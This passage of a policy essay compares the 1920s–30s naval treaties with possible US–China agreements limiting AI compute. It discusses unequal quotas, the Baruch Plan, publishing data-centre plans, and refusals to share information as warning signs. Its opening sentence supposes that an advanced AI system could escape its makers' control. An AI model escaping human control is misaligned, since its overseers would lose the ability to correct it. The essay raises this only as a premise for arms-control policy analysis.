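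An AI agreement could be more stable than the naval treaties if governments came to believe that an advanced AI system could escape its makers' control, because each would then have a reason to restrain itself whatever its rivals did. Britain, Japan and the United States feared only one another's battleships. Finke assumes that governments would take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump, who called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, does not seem to take it that seriously. Even shared fear might not be enough, since several Japanese leaders expected a naval race to be disastrous and could not prevent one.

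### Lessons that survive

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. She found that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, partly because it shows what is unlikely to work. One of her examples, the Baruch Plan, supports a lesson from the naval ratio. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

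Japan accepted an unequal naval treaty in 1922, but it got a freeze on Pacific bases in return and always meant to ask for a better ratio. An unequal compute treaty would probably need a similar exchange, perhaps involving chips, and a way to revise the quotas before the weaker side rejected them altogether. The exchange would discourage a member from leaving only if its leaders believed they would lose what they had gained. Japan's navy gave up the freeze on bases when the U.S. Congress seemed unlikely to pay for any.

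A country that may build more than it already has under a treaty is less alarming to the other members if it says in advance what it will build. Senator Walsh wanted the United States to announce its plans in this way in 1930, but the Senate refused. Members of a treaty limiting compute could publish their plans for large data centres several years ahead, even if they kept their algorithms secret.

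A refusal to exchange information can also be a warning sign in itself. Japan refused in 1936 while it was hiding the design of Yamato. The United States and China have begun by sharing testing methods and incident reports, before agreeing to any limit. If either stopped sharing them while saying that it didn't want a race, the other should give the refusal more weight than the assurance.
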